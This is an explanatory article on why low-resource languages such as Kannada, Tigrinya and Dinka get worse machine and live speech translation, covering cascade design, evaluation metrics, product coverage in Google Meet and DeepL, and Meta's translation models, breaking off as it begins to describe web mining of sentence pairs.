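# Low-resource languages and unequal access to machine translation and live speech translation

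## What a low-resource language is and how speech translation works

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. Nearly all of it now uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than from rules written by linguists. The examples are mostly sentences that people have already translated. Of the world's more than 7,000 languages, a few dozen have millions of translated sentences and large stores of transcribed speech available to developers. Most of the others have almost no such data. Researchers call these low-resource languages, and their speakers get worse translation or no translation at all.

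Speech translation turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. Live speech translation does this while the person is still speaking, or within seconds, and video-call software, phones and earbuds now offer it. A product that is said to "have" a language may still translate it badly, or may translate it well in writing but have no voice to read the result aloud. Even a product that produces good spoken translations is of little use to a patient whose hospital has not bought it.

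Researchers often apply the term "low-resource" to Greek, Ukrainian and Kannada, the main language of the south Indian state of Karnataka. Yet by late 2026, all three are far better served than the great majority of the world's languages.

### One sentence through a cascade

Suppose a colleague on a video call says in Kannada *nānu nāḷe baruvudilla*, "I will not come tomorrow" (word for word, "I tomorrow come-not"). The usual way to translate this is a cascade, a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the sound into Kannada text, a text translator turns that into English text, and speech synthesis (also called text-to-speech) turns the English text into audio.

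*Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces this design from JANUS, an early system with separate modules for understanding and translating speech, to the industrial systems of Google and Huawei. Microsoft's developer guide, *What is speech translation?*, describes the same chain. The company's service returns provisional transcripts and translations while the person is still talking, and an optional synthetic voice reads out the final text. The provisional translations add to the price. In the guide's pricing example, an hour of speech comes to 10,000 characters, and Microsoft bills three times that number for an extra output language because the service retranslates the same words as the sentence grows.

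The Kannada sentence shows why a live system needs those revisions. An English listener expects "will not" straight after "I", but Kannada puts the verb and the negation together in the last word. The translator has to wait for that word, or guess it and then correct the guess. For this reason, Geleta, Sodoma and Gamper (2025) used a longer delay for Kannada than for Greek, Mandarin or Ukrainian when they simulated translated meetings in *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings*.

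Each stage learns from a different kind of data. Recognition needs recordings with transcripts. Text translation needs parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) say that a competitive translation model needs millions of examples, compared with about 100,000 for a competent question-answering model. Synthesis needs fewer hours of recordings than recognition, but they must be clean recordings of a speaker reading a known text. Translating Kannada speech into English speech requires a Kannada recogniser and an English voice, while the reverse requires an English recogniser and a Kannada voice. A system can therefore work well with spoken input in a language but be unable to produce speech in it.

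Mistakes add up along the chain. Say that recognition preserves the meaning of 95% of sentences, translation 90% and synthesis 95%, and that the failures are independent of one another. Then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81,

and about 81% of sentences arrive intact, although no single stage loses more than one in ten. An exchange of ten sentences gets through without a single loss about one time in eight.

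The assumption that the stages fail independently is a simplification. A mumbled, rambling sentence is hard for both the recogniser and the translator, and when both fail on the same sentences, fewer sentences fail overall. With these three rates, the true figure could be anywhere from 80%, if no two stages ever fail on the same sentence, to 90%, if the failures overlap as much as possible. Lower rates would affect the figure much more than overlap does. For a language with less data, the rates might be 80%, 75% and 90%, and if failures were independent, only 54% of sentences would get through all three stages correctly.

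Systems also often use English as an intermediate language. A system that translates Greek speech into Kannada may first translate the Greek into English and then the English into Kannada, because parallel text with English is much easier to find than Greek–Kannada text. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter- and Bandwidth-Efficient Edge-cloud Many-to-Many Speech-to-Text Translation*, describe this extra step as a source of compounding errors. In the first example above, another translation step at 90% would lower the 81% to 73%.

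### Direct speech translation

In a cascade, the text translator receives only the transcript, so it cannot use the audio to correct a word that the recogniser got wrong. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) gives this weakness as its first argument against cascades. The transcript also omits tone of voice. Direct speech translation removes the problem by training one model to translate speech in one language into text or speech in another without a transcript.

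Direct systems need training data that pairs recordings in one language with translations in another. Such data is scarcer than transcripts or parallel text, and *Listening or Reading?* gives this shortage as the main reason direct systems tend to do worse than cascades. Du and colleagues trained a 45-language model on 398.5 hours of such data in total, with fewer than 10 hours for any language. This was enough because they started from a speech encoder and a language model already trained on far larger collections.

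An intermediate design uses a large language model that accepts audio. The model writes a transcript and then translates it with the original audio still available, so in principle it can recover from a transcription error.

Cascades are ahead of direct systems for now, though the question is still open. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that in recent rounds of IWSLT, the yearly evaluation campaign for speech translation, cascades again beat direct systems across several language pairs and recording conditions, especially when they combined a strong recogniser with a strong language model. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found that cascades also led by a wide margin on speech with natural hesitations and restarts, where relying on a transcript might be expected to do the most harm. The best open-source result in that comparison makes cascades look better than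 they would be in live use, because it relied on human transcripts, which no live system has, but the best commercial result used automatic transcripts.

Noise may change whether a cascade or a direct model performs better. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared a cascade with a model that took audio directly and used roughly the same language model. The test used written Korean questions converted to synthetic speech, with noise added. The direct model answered better. This result is only suggestive for translation because the task was question answering, but the damage occurs during speech recognition, a step that cascades for both tasks share.

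*Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) used a machine translation pipeline to create the missing pairs of speech and translation, and concluded that direct translation may overtake the transcribe-first approach as such data grows. This method requires recordings and decent machine translation, so it is more useful for Spanish than for Kannada, and less useful still for a language with no good text translator.

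### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little of the data needed to train a given system, though there is no agreed threshold for how little. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, reviewed 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 on languages described as low-resource and found no agreed definition. The most common reason for using the label was a lack of data, especially labelled data, which consists of examples that people have marked up for a particular task. Other reasons included a shortage of money, linguists, basic software or native speakers. The label is applied both to languages with few speakers and to Quechua, which has millions.

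Speaker numbers are a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. *IndicTrans2* (2023), a paper on translation for India's 22 scheduled languages, gives Kannada 43.7 million native speakers, based on the 2011 census, and about 10 million more people speak it as a second language, according to *FairI Tales* (2025). Estimates for Ukrainian usually range from 30 to 40 million native speakers, and the war has made any count less certain. The language list in *Phonological distances for linguistic typology and the origin of Indo-European languages* (2026) gives Greek 12.3 million. That list gives Kannada only 35.3 million, well under the 2011 census, so its counts are probably old and the Greek figure is best rounded to about 12 million.

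Kannada has the most speakers of the three languages, but it had by far the least parallel text in the training set behind *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021). The set had 14,303 sentence pairs for Kannada, 999,963 for Ukrainian and 999,980 for Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. The two figures just under a million look like a cap that the compilers imposed, in which case the real gap was even wider. Joshi and colleagues open their paper with a similar comparison of two national languages, which they leave the reader to guess. One has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the catalogues they searched. The other has 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 datasets.

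"Low-resource" has no common definition, so the same language can get different labels. Geleta and colleagues call Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian low-resource for machine translation, though only in passing, when explaining why they chose them. *INCLUDE* (2024), a test of regional knowledge in many languages, labels Kannada "low" but Greek and Ukrainian "mid". *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) classes Greek and Ukrainian as medium. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), which sorts languages by the amount of plain text available, classes both as high, and its Ukrainian text reaches the study's cap of about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

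The oddest list is in Du and colleagues' speech translation paper. It classes Bengali as high-resource; Greek, Russian and Portuguese as medium; and Swedish, Khmer and Lao as low. The grouping cannot be based on the quantity of written text, because Swedish has plenty. Such labels mean little without knowing the task and whether the author was counting hours of speech, sentence pairs or web pages, but most are defensible once that is clear.

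Joshi and colleagues produced the closest thing to a common scale. They grouped almost 2,500 languages into six clusters according to how much unlabelled and labelled data each language had. They measured unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, from the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association.

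| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Ukrainian, Indonesian |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
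| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, which have virtually no labelled or unlabelled data. Class 1 languages have some unlabelled text but almost no labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data.

Ukrainian is one of the original examples of class 3. *SIB-200* (2023), a test set that reports the class of each language it covers, also lists Greek in class 3 and puts Kannada in class 1. Later researchers often group the six classes into three. *Aya Dataset* (2024) treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, 3 as mid-resource and 4 to 5 as high-resource, but warns that any such grouping is imperfect. Greek and Ukrainian are mid-resource under this grouping, and only Kannada is low-resource.

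Sources disagree on Kannada's class. *IndicTrans2* also uses Joshi and colleagues' scale, but puts Kannada in class 5, alongside English, rather than class 1. Bengali also moves from 3 to 5, Gujarati from 1 to 4, and Konkani from 2 to 1, so the change for Kannada does not look like an isolated error. The *IndicTrans2* team most likely reassessed the languages using their own view of what data India now has. Any reference to Kannada as "class 1" or "class 5" needs a source and a date.

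The scale also counts every dataset as one unit, whatever its size, and every Wikipedia page as one unit. Its authors accepted this weakness to make the counts comparable. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3 with Ukrainian and Hebrew, but a single bot wrote most of its millions of Wikipedia articles.

### Test sets and scores

To compare languages, researchers need the same material in each. The standard written set is FLORES, about 3,000 sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites that professionals translated into some 200 languages. Its spoken counterpart, FLEURS, consists of recordings of native speakers reading FLORES sentences aloud in 102 languages. Since the Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian versions all mean the same thing, a worse score for one of them cannot come from harder content.

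Both sets are easier than everyday language. The sentences are edited prose, and FLEURS speakers read them aloud, without the interruptions and false starts of conversation. Every version other than the English is a translation, and *SIB-200*, which builds on FLORES, notes that translated text differs somewhat from what people naturally write in the language.

Speech recognition has its own score, the word error rate, which is the number of words the transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. Suppose the recogniser drops the ending *-illa* from the Kannada sentence and writes *nānu nāḷe baruvudu*. The "not" is lost and one word in three is wrong, a rate of 33%. An English recogniser that drops "not" from "I will not come tomorrow" makes the same error but loses one word in five, a rate of 20%. Kannada expresses in one word what English expresses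 in several, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

The rate also weights all words equally, so a misspelt *nānu* would have produced the same 33% and harmed nobody. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA* makes the broader point that, in cascades generally, a seemingly minor transcript error can still make the whole task fail.

BLEU is the oldest widely used score for translations. It measures what share of the machine's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation, averages these shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. A simplified version that uses only single words and pairs shows how it behaves. If the reference is "I will not come tomorrow" and a system produces "I will come tomorrow", all four of its words and two of its three pairs match. The geometric mean of 1 and 2/3 is 0.82. Because the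 output has four words and the reference has five, this is multiplied by a penalty factor of 0.78, which gives 0.64, or 64 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If another system produces "Tomorrow I am not coming", three of its five words match but none of its pairs do, so it scores 0.

So the translation with the meaning reversed scores 64 and the correct one scores 0. Researchers compute BLEU over hundreds of sentences, where such errors partly average out, but it still measures shared wording. The chrF++ score would also have missed the absent "not", but it reduces the problem by comparing short runs of characters as well as words, so "coming" gets some credit for its overlap with "come". Comparing characters helps with languages such as Greek, Ukrainian and Kannada, in which a word takes many endings and a translator can choose the right word in a slightly wrong form.

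All such scores are unreliable for comparing translations into different languages. If a sentence takes three words in Kannada and five in English, one wrong ending spoils a third of the Kannada words but a fifth of the English ones, and it breaks up a larger share of the Kannada word runs. Khmer, Burmese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words, so BLEU needs a rule for splitting the text, and the rule affects the score. A variant called spBLEU, which Du and colleagues use, splits every language into word pieces with one shared tool. Even then, scores of 25 into Kannada and 25 into English do not necessarily mean equally good translations. Scores are much more reliable for comparing two systems that translate the same sentences into the same language.

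Studies regularly find that translation into English scores higher than translation out of it. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* found this pattern in all three systems it tested in both directions, and attributed it to the huge amount of English in their training data. That explanation is very probably right, but the comparison is between scores for different output languages, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

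COMET is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation. Unlike BLEU, it can recognise a good paraphrase, and its scores generally agree better with human judgments. But it needs an underlying model that has learned the language being scored. The common versions of COMET are built on XLM-R, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages. That training covered only 90 of the 205 languages and scripts in *SIB-200*.

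*SIB-200* also tests models on languages outside that range. The models sort FLORES sentences into seven topics after training on examples in the same language. XLM-R got 90% right in Kannada and 89% in Greek. In N'Ko, a West African language with its own alphabet, it got 23%, while a far simpler classifier got 70% on the same sentences. XLM-R still scored 87.5% in Asturian, which is close to Spanish, although its training data did not include Asturian. Such models have trouble with unfamiliar scripts and with languages that lack well-documented relatives, but a metric built on one will still produce scores for those languages.

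COMET scores can also mislead at the low end, where a score in the high twenties can mean that a translation has failed completely. When Du and colleagues ran a standard cascade on Khmer speech, it averaged 0.0 on spBLEU over 44 output languages, so practically nothing matched the reference translations. The same output scored 28.8 on COMET. For Burmese, the two scores were 0.1 and 28.0.

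## Which live translation products speak Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian

In 2025, Geleta and colleagues at Microsoft wanted people to follow video meetings held in Greek, Kannada, Mandarin and Ukrainian through a live English translation. They had human speakers record the English instead of using a translation system. They said a real system would have added errors and uneven delays, and that the machine translation systems of the time had no speech synthesis for some of the languages.

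By December 2026, Google had a live translation model that produces speech in Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian. DeepL, a German translation company, offers spoken output in Greek and Ukrainian, using voices from outside suppliers, but does not offer Kannada at all. Neither company lists live speech support for Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, or Dinka, one of the main languages of South Sudan.

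### What the Microsoft study measured

Most commercial live translators play the translated voice identically in both ears, so it doesn't seem to come from any particular direction. Geleta and colleagues tested whether listeners understand more when each translated voice comes from the side of the screen where its speaker appears.

Eight bilingual speakers, two for each language, acted out workplace conversations of about a minute, such as a discussion of job applicants or plans for a cooking class. Each speaker also recorded the English version of their own lines, so the translation was in the same voice as the original. The researchers delayed the English to imitate a live system and turned the original speech down by 18 decibels. The 47 listeners were all Microsoft employees who knew little or nothing of the languages. Each heard eight conversations, two under each of four audio arrangements,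 and took a short multiple-choice quiz after each conversation.

The estimated chance of a correct answer was 59.5% in the ordinary arrangement, with the same English in both ears, and 75.8% when each voice came from its speaker's side. Each listener answered eight questions per arrangement, so these figures correspond to about 4.8 and 6.1 correct answers. Adding a slight echo to the original speech, to make it seem further away, reduced the benefit (68.6%). Playing the translation in only one ear, as some professional interpreting systems do, was no better than the ordinary arrangement (58.1%).

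The paper's abstract describes this as doubled comprehension, but only the odds of a right answer doubled. They rose from 0.595/0.405 ≈ 1.47 in the ordinary arrangement to 0.758/0.242 ≈ 3.13 with placed voices, slightly more than double. The share of right answers rose from 59.5% to 75.8%, a relative increase of about 27%, which is still a large gain given that the wording of the translation did not change.

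Accuracy rose most clearly on questions about the people mentioned, such as who is allergic to shellfish, from 39.6% to 62.7%. On questions about which speaker had said something, where one would expect placement to help most, it rose from 66.7% to 77.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

The study did not measure translation quality. The researchers wrote the English to sound fluent, and bilingual speakers checked the versions in their own languages. Yet listeners in the ordinary arrangement missed four questions in ten. Some of those misses were surely lapses of memory, but how many is unknown because the study had no group listening to the same meetings held in English. Still, the result suggests that people lose a good deal in a translated meeting even when the translation is close to perfect, and a real system's errors would add to that loss.

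Nor did the study measure any gap between languages. It reports no scores by language, and its design would make such scores hard to interpret. The two Greek speakers were women and the two Ukrainian speakers were men, while the Kannada and Mandarin pairs each had one man and one woman. The Greek and Ukrainian pairs also acted out different scripts from the other two. (One quiz question in their set is faulty: it asks what Christian will bring to a rehearsal, although in the script it is Cory who offers to bring something.)

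These differences matter for interpreting one of the study's results. When asked who had said something, listeners were right 46.2% of the time for pairs of the same gender and 85.2% for mixed pairs. Geleta and colleagues attribute the gap to similar voices, which several listeners complained about. They are probably right, but the two percentages also compare Greek and Ukrainian with Kannada and Mandarin, so the study cannot separate the effect of voice similarity from that of language.

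The paper does not specify which languages lacked speech synthesis, or in which systems. The gap would not have affected this experiment, because all the translated speech was in English. A live system would have needed a Kannada voice only for replies from English speakers, and the study did not include any. So the wish for controlled timing and error-free translation better explains the human recordings.

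### Google Meet from captions to speech

Even so, the remark about synthesis was a good description of Google Meet, one of the main video-call services. Meet has translated captions, which show the translation as text on the screen, and speech translation, which reads it aloud.

Translated captions came first and covered far more languages. Google (2024) announced in June that it was adding 52 caption languages for a total of 69, including Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian. Users could translate from any of the 69 into any other, giving 4,692 combinations (69 × 68). A Greek speaker and a Kannada speaker could therefore already read each other's words in translation without knowing English. Google still lists all three languages on its help page for translated captions.

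Speech translation began about a year later with a single pair, English and Spanish, as Android Authority reported in May 2025. Google (2026) made the feature generally available in February and promised to bring it to phones. When Google (2026) did so in April, the feature still paired English only with Spanish, French, German, Portuguese or Italian. Only one pair could be active in a meeting, so a call between a Spanish speaker, a French speaker and an English speaker could not be translated for everyone. Every pair included English, so a French speaker and a German speaker could not use the feature to translate between their languages.

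Google's help page for the feature, *Learn about Speech Translation*, still listed those limits in August 2026. For more than two years, then, most Meet users could read a live translation into Kannada but not hear one.

A lack of voices does not explain this, since Google's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* describes an earlier headphone feature that already translated speech in over 70 languages. In its example, an English speaker hears a Hindi speaker's words in English through headphones, and the phone then plays the reply aloud in Hindi. Google's language coverage differed greatly between products, so a statement such as "Google supports Kannada" was true or false depending on which product a person was using.

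Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026. The model translates speech into speech continuously, staying a few seconds behind the speaker and imitating their intonation and pace. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced that it would be available in the Google Translate app immediately and in Meet later in the year, with more than 70 languages in both.

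Meet supports somewhat fewer languages. On 22 October, Google (2026) expanded speech translation in Meet to 63 languages in any combination, raising the number of language pairs from five to 1,953. Meet now detects which language a person is speaking, and each listener chooses the language they want to hear. A meeting can include several languages, and a speaker can switch between them.

Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, lists 76 supported languages, counting Chinese and Portuguese once each, including Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian. Meet's total is only 63, so a language the model supports may not work in Meet. Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian are very probably among the 63, since all three are on the model's list and were already in Meet's captions. Zulu may be available in Meet only as captions. It comes last on the model's list, but Intermind's *Google Meet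 live translation (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes Meet's list as running from Afrikaans to Vietnamese, which would exclude Zulu if that list is also alphabetical.

Google's 2026 model covers every language that Meet could caption in 2024, plus eight more: Akan, Belarusian, Croatian, Danish, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Punjabi and Sindhi. In two years, about 60 languages that already had live captions gained spoken translation, or at least became eligible for it, while only eight languages were new. Kannada benefited because it was already on the list. Tigrinya and Dinka were missing in 2024 and still are. Amharic, the Ethiopian language that shares a script with Tigrinya, was covered in both years, but that doesn't help Tigrinya speakers who don't know Amharic.

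Google's newest model, announced on 2 December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026), mainly improves speed. According to Google's figures, reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026), the wait before the translated voice starts has fallen from over three seconds to under two, across more than 70 languages. Google probably has not dropped Greek, Kannada or Ukrainian from the new model, but a total of "more than 70" does not confirm that any one of them is included.

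Short delays matter to listeners. In the Microsoft study, 33 of the 47 listeners complained about the lag or about hearing two voices at once, which was the most common complaint. Some closed their eyes because the faces no longer matched the voices. But the two-second figure is the delay before the translation starts, for all languages combined, and Kannada may well take longer because its verb comes at the end of the sentence.

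### DeepL and its outside suppliers

DeepL sells live speech translation to other companies through its Voice API, which developers build into their own software. Unusually, DeepL's *Supported Voice Languages* shows who supplies each stage of the cascade for each language.

DeepL does all the text translation itself but relies on outside suppliers for speech recognition and speech synthesis in many languages. The table has 48 entries, some of them regional varieties such as British and American English. DeepL provides its own speech recognition for 23 entries and its own synthetic voice for 17 of those 23.

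DeepL recognises Ukrainian speech with its own technology and gets the Ukrainian voice from a supplier. For Greek, suppliers provide both the speech recognition and the voice. The suppliers' recognition cannot yet detect the language automatically, so someone has to tell the system in advance that a speaker will be using Greek, but not that a speaker will be using Ukrainian. This is a small nuisance in a planned meeting between two companies, but it could make the system of little use at a help desk where nobody knows what language the next caller speaks.

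Bengali, Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese have speech recognition and translation, but no supplier offers a synthetic voice for them. The last five are official languages of the European Union, and Bengali has more than 200 million native speakers. An Estonian speaker can talk and have an English listener hear the translation, but has to read the reply. Kannada is not in the table, although Tamil, a related south Indian language, is listed with suppliers for both recognition and voice.

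Relying on a supplier means that DeepL's coverage depends on contracts as well as technology, and that it can list a language whose speech data it has never collected. Quality is not necessarily worse, since a specialist's Greek voice could be better than one DeepL would have built itself.

Google also supports fewer languages for spoken output than for speech recognition, though the drop is less sharp. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Google's new transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, handles over 85 languages, compared with 76 on the list for spoken translation. Companies differ in how they count regional varieties, so small differences between these totals mean little, but the total for spoken output is nearly always the lower one.

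### Coverage by language

The table shows what Google and DeepL document for live translation. "Supplier" means another company provides that stage. A "no" applies only to the product in that row. Other live translation services, such as those in Microsoft Teams, Zoom or Apple's devices, may differ. Translators for typed text cover many more languages than any of these products.

| Product | Date of language list | Language | Speech in | Text out | Speech out |
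|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet translated captions | June 2024 | Greek, Kannada, Ukrainian | yes | yes | no |
| | | Tigrinya, Dinka | no | no | no |
| Meet speech translation, before expansion | August 2026 | all five | no | no | no |
| Meet speech translation, 63 languages | October 2026 | Greek, Kannada, Ukrainian | very probably | very probably | very probably |
| | | Tigrinya, Dinka | no (not in the model) | no | no |
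| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | August 2026 | Greek, Kannada, Ukrainian | yes | yes | yes |
| | | Tigrinya, Dinka | no | no | no |
| DeepL Voice | undated | Greek | supplier | yes | supplier |
| | | Ukrainian | yes | yes | supplier |
| | | Kannada, Tigrinya, Dinka | no | no | no |

For Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, "text out" means a transcript of the translated speech, which developers can switch on. In Meet, the captions match the translated audio while speech translation is running.

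The model in the Gemini row was also still a preview, the stage before general availability, according to the documentation for its August release on Google's cloud platform. Developers can already build products with it, and the ride-hailing company Grab was testing it for calls between drivers and travellers, who make more than 10 million voice calls a month through its app. Kannada or Ukrainian speakers may therefore first encounter live translation in an app from a company other than Google.

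### Plans, time limits and devices

Speech translation in Meet requires a paid plan, but only one person in the meeting needs to have it. If the organiser has an eligible Google Workspace or Google AI subscription, all participants can use the feature, including guests from other organisations. In a direct call between two people, either person's plan is enough. This helps a Kannada-speaking guest of a large company, but not a small charity that runs its own meetings on free accounts.

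The basic eligible plans allow 90 minutes of speech translation per meeting, and the more expensive ones allow eight hours. A half-day training course on a basic plan would lose its translated audio partway through. According to Intermind's comparison, which lists no time limit for translated captions, users can also embed the captions in a recording, so captions remain the fallback when the audio runs out.

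Access to the captions also depends on Google's pricing. In 2024, Google planned to remove translated captions from its ordinary Workspace subscriptions from 22 January 2025 and offer them only with paid AI add-ons. A week before that date, it announced that customers on four business and enterprise plans would keep them. A company holding meetings in Greek and English could easily have lost the feature without any change in the technology.

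Some restrictions depend on how a person joins. People who dial in by telephone get no speech translation, though they often do so because their internet connection is poor or they have no suitable device. People in a conference room with Google's meeting equipment can hear translations of remote colleagues, but Meet does not translate what they say themselves. If a team in Athens joins a call with London from one of these rooms, the team can hear translations of its English-speaking colleagues, who get no translation of the team's Greek.

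Meet also does not translate speech in live streams, recordings or calls that use client-side encryption, in which the customer holds the keys. Availability varies by region and age, and according to the help page as of August 2026, participants under 18 were excluded. An organisation's administrator can turn the feature off for meetings its staff host. Speakers can refuse to have their voice translated, which is a reasonable protection but leaves the listener dependent on captions.

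The Google Translate app has fewer conditions. Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in the app for everyone on Android and iOS, with any headphones, and began adding an Android mode that plays the translation through the phone's earpiece, as in a phone call. According to McNeal, Gemini 4 Live Translate came to the app on launch day, and to Meet for subscribers to Google's AI plans, while Meet's business customers have to wait. Two people in the same room can therefore use the latest model for free before some companies that pay for Workspace get it, provided they have a recent phone and the app supports their language.

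Apple's live translation depends much more on the device. AirPods translate the other person's speech into the wearer's ears, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods*. The feature requires AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, AirPods Pro 2 or later, or AirPods Max 2. It also requires an iPhone that runs iOS 26 or later and supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The wearer first downloads both languages. If the other person has no compatible AirPods, they can read the wearer's translated reply on the iPhone or hear it from the phone's speaker.

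After the download, all processing takes place on the iPhone. This helps with private conversations and should also help where the connection is weak, whereas Google warns that a poor network can reduce translation quality in Meet. However, Apple has to supply a downloadable model for each language, and the user needs fairly expensive hardware. Apple also cautions that some features are not available in all regions or languages.

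### Published accuracy

Coverage lists mark both Spanish and Kannada as "yes", and the companies' documentation gives little information about how different the two are. A model card describes a model's design, tests and known weaknesses. Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)*, gives no accuracy figure for any language and refers readers to separate evaluation documents. DeepL's table shows only whether each function exists.

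Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes transcription results on FLEURS, the read-aloud test set, for "a set of top languages and locales". A result for the leading languages is of little use to a Kannada speaker. FLEURS includes Kannada, Greek and Ukrainian recordings, so a company that has run the test on those languages could easily publish a figure for each.

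The companies are more open about the kinds of error to expect. On its help page for Meet, Google warns that live translation makes more mistakes than translation from text or a recording, including unintelligible words and nouns with the wrong gender. It advises users to rephrase when something seems to have gone wrong and to keep translated captions on as a check. Apple advises users to check important information. However, a listener who does not know the speaker's language often cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

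Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, another guide for developers, lists faults specific to Gemini 3.5. The model has trouble identifying the language when a speaker has a heavy accent or switches languages rapidly, or when two languages are similar, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Google expects this to affect only the transcript of the original speech, not the accuracy of the translation. Ukrainian would be a good test of that, since many Ukrainians switch between Ukrainian and Russian in the same conversation.

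The synthetic voice can also change after a long pause, take on the wrong gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The Microsoft study suggests that the last fault could make conversations much harder to follow. Its listeners were far worse at telling who had said what when the two voices were alike, even though the translations were flawless. If a model gives two Kannada speakers the same English voice, it can translate every sentence correctly and still leave the listener unsure which of them agreed to do the work.

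## Meta's text translation models and the shortage of training data

Google and DeepL list no live speech translation for Tigrinya or Dinka, but Meta has had a model that translates written text in both languages since 2022. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, NLLB-200, which covers about 200 languages. Meta released it for anyone to download.

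In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) raised the number of languages to more than 1,600. They built two translators on Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose language model. OMT-LLaMA is a language model with extra training on translation, and its largest version has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OMT-NLLB is a dedicated translator with 3 billion parameters. It can translate from 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

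Alastruey and colleagues quote an estimate that 88% of the world's population speaks one of the 200 most used languages as a first or second language. The 200 languages Meta chose in 2022 are not exactly the same ones, but the estimate suggests that the languages added since matter most to the remaining 12%, about a billion people, and to those who would rather not use their second language.

### How quality falls as data shrinks

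Costa-jussà and colleagues call a language low-resource if it has fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs. Alastruey and colleagues checked this threshold by plotting their model's translation quality against the amount of parallel text for 1,560 languages. Quality shifted at around a million pairs and again at about 40,000, which is roughly a Bible translation plus one other source.

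The table shows chrF++ scores at the chosen levels. The test is BOUQuET, a set of paragraphs that linguists wrote for Meta, now in 275 languages. "Omnilingual" is the 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA.

| Level | Sentence pairs | Into English, NLLB-200 | Into English, Omnilingual | Out of English, NLLB-200 | Out of English, Omnilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | over 50 million | 61.5 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
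| Mid | 1 to 50 million | 52.4 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 32.1 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Zero | under 1,000 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

The into-English columns, which share an output language, are the safer ones to compare. They fall by about two thirds from top to bottom.

The scores in the bottom row are close to meaningless. When NLLB-200 did not support a language, the researchers had it translate into the nearest language it did support. NLLB-200 still scored slightly higher than the new model in that row, so a chrF++ score of 12 or 13 can come from shared names, numbers and letter sequences that match by chance.

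The model translates a few languages well despite having under 1,000 pairs for them, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. It translates a few others badly even with over a million pairs. Alastruey and colleagues suspect that the data for these languages is very poor or very narrow, or that the model splits up their script badly.

### Paying translators

The most direct remedy for the shortage of training data is to commission translations. For a collection called MeDLEy, Meta's linguists wrote 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, and paid for translations into 109 low-resource languages. To make such a small collection as useful as possible for training, they built the paragraphs around a list of 61 grammatical features, such as conditionals and marks of respect.

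Alastruey and colleagues tested the collection on five African languages: Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Ganda. An ordinary Llama model improved from 10.1 to 22.4 chrF++ when translating from English and from 16.8 to 25.7 when translating into English. NLLB-200, which had already been trained on these languages, gained only about one point in each direction.

English is often the wrong language to translate from, because many fluent speakers of small languages have Spanish, French, Swahili or Indonesian as their other language. Meta found that suppliers who worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost. It therefore made MeDLEy available in eight widely spoken languages, and translators could start from whichever they knew.

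But a million sentence pairs is about 450 times the size of MeDLEy. Nobody will commission that many translations for each of a thousand languages, so both projects also relied on automatic methods.

### Mining sentence pairs from the web

Mining looks for sentences on the web that happen to be translations of each other. For Kannada and English it works roughly like this:

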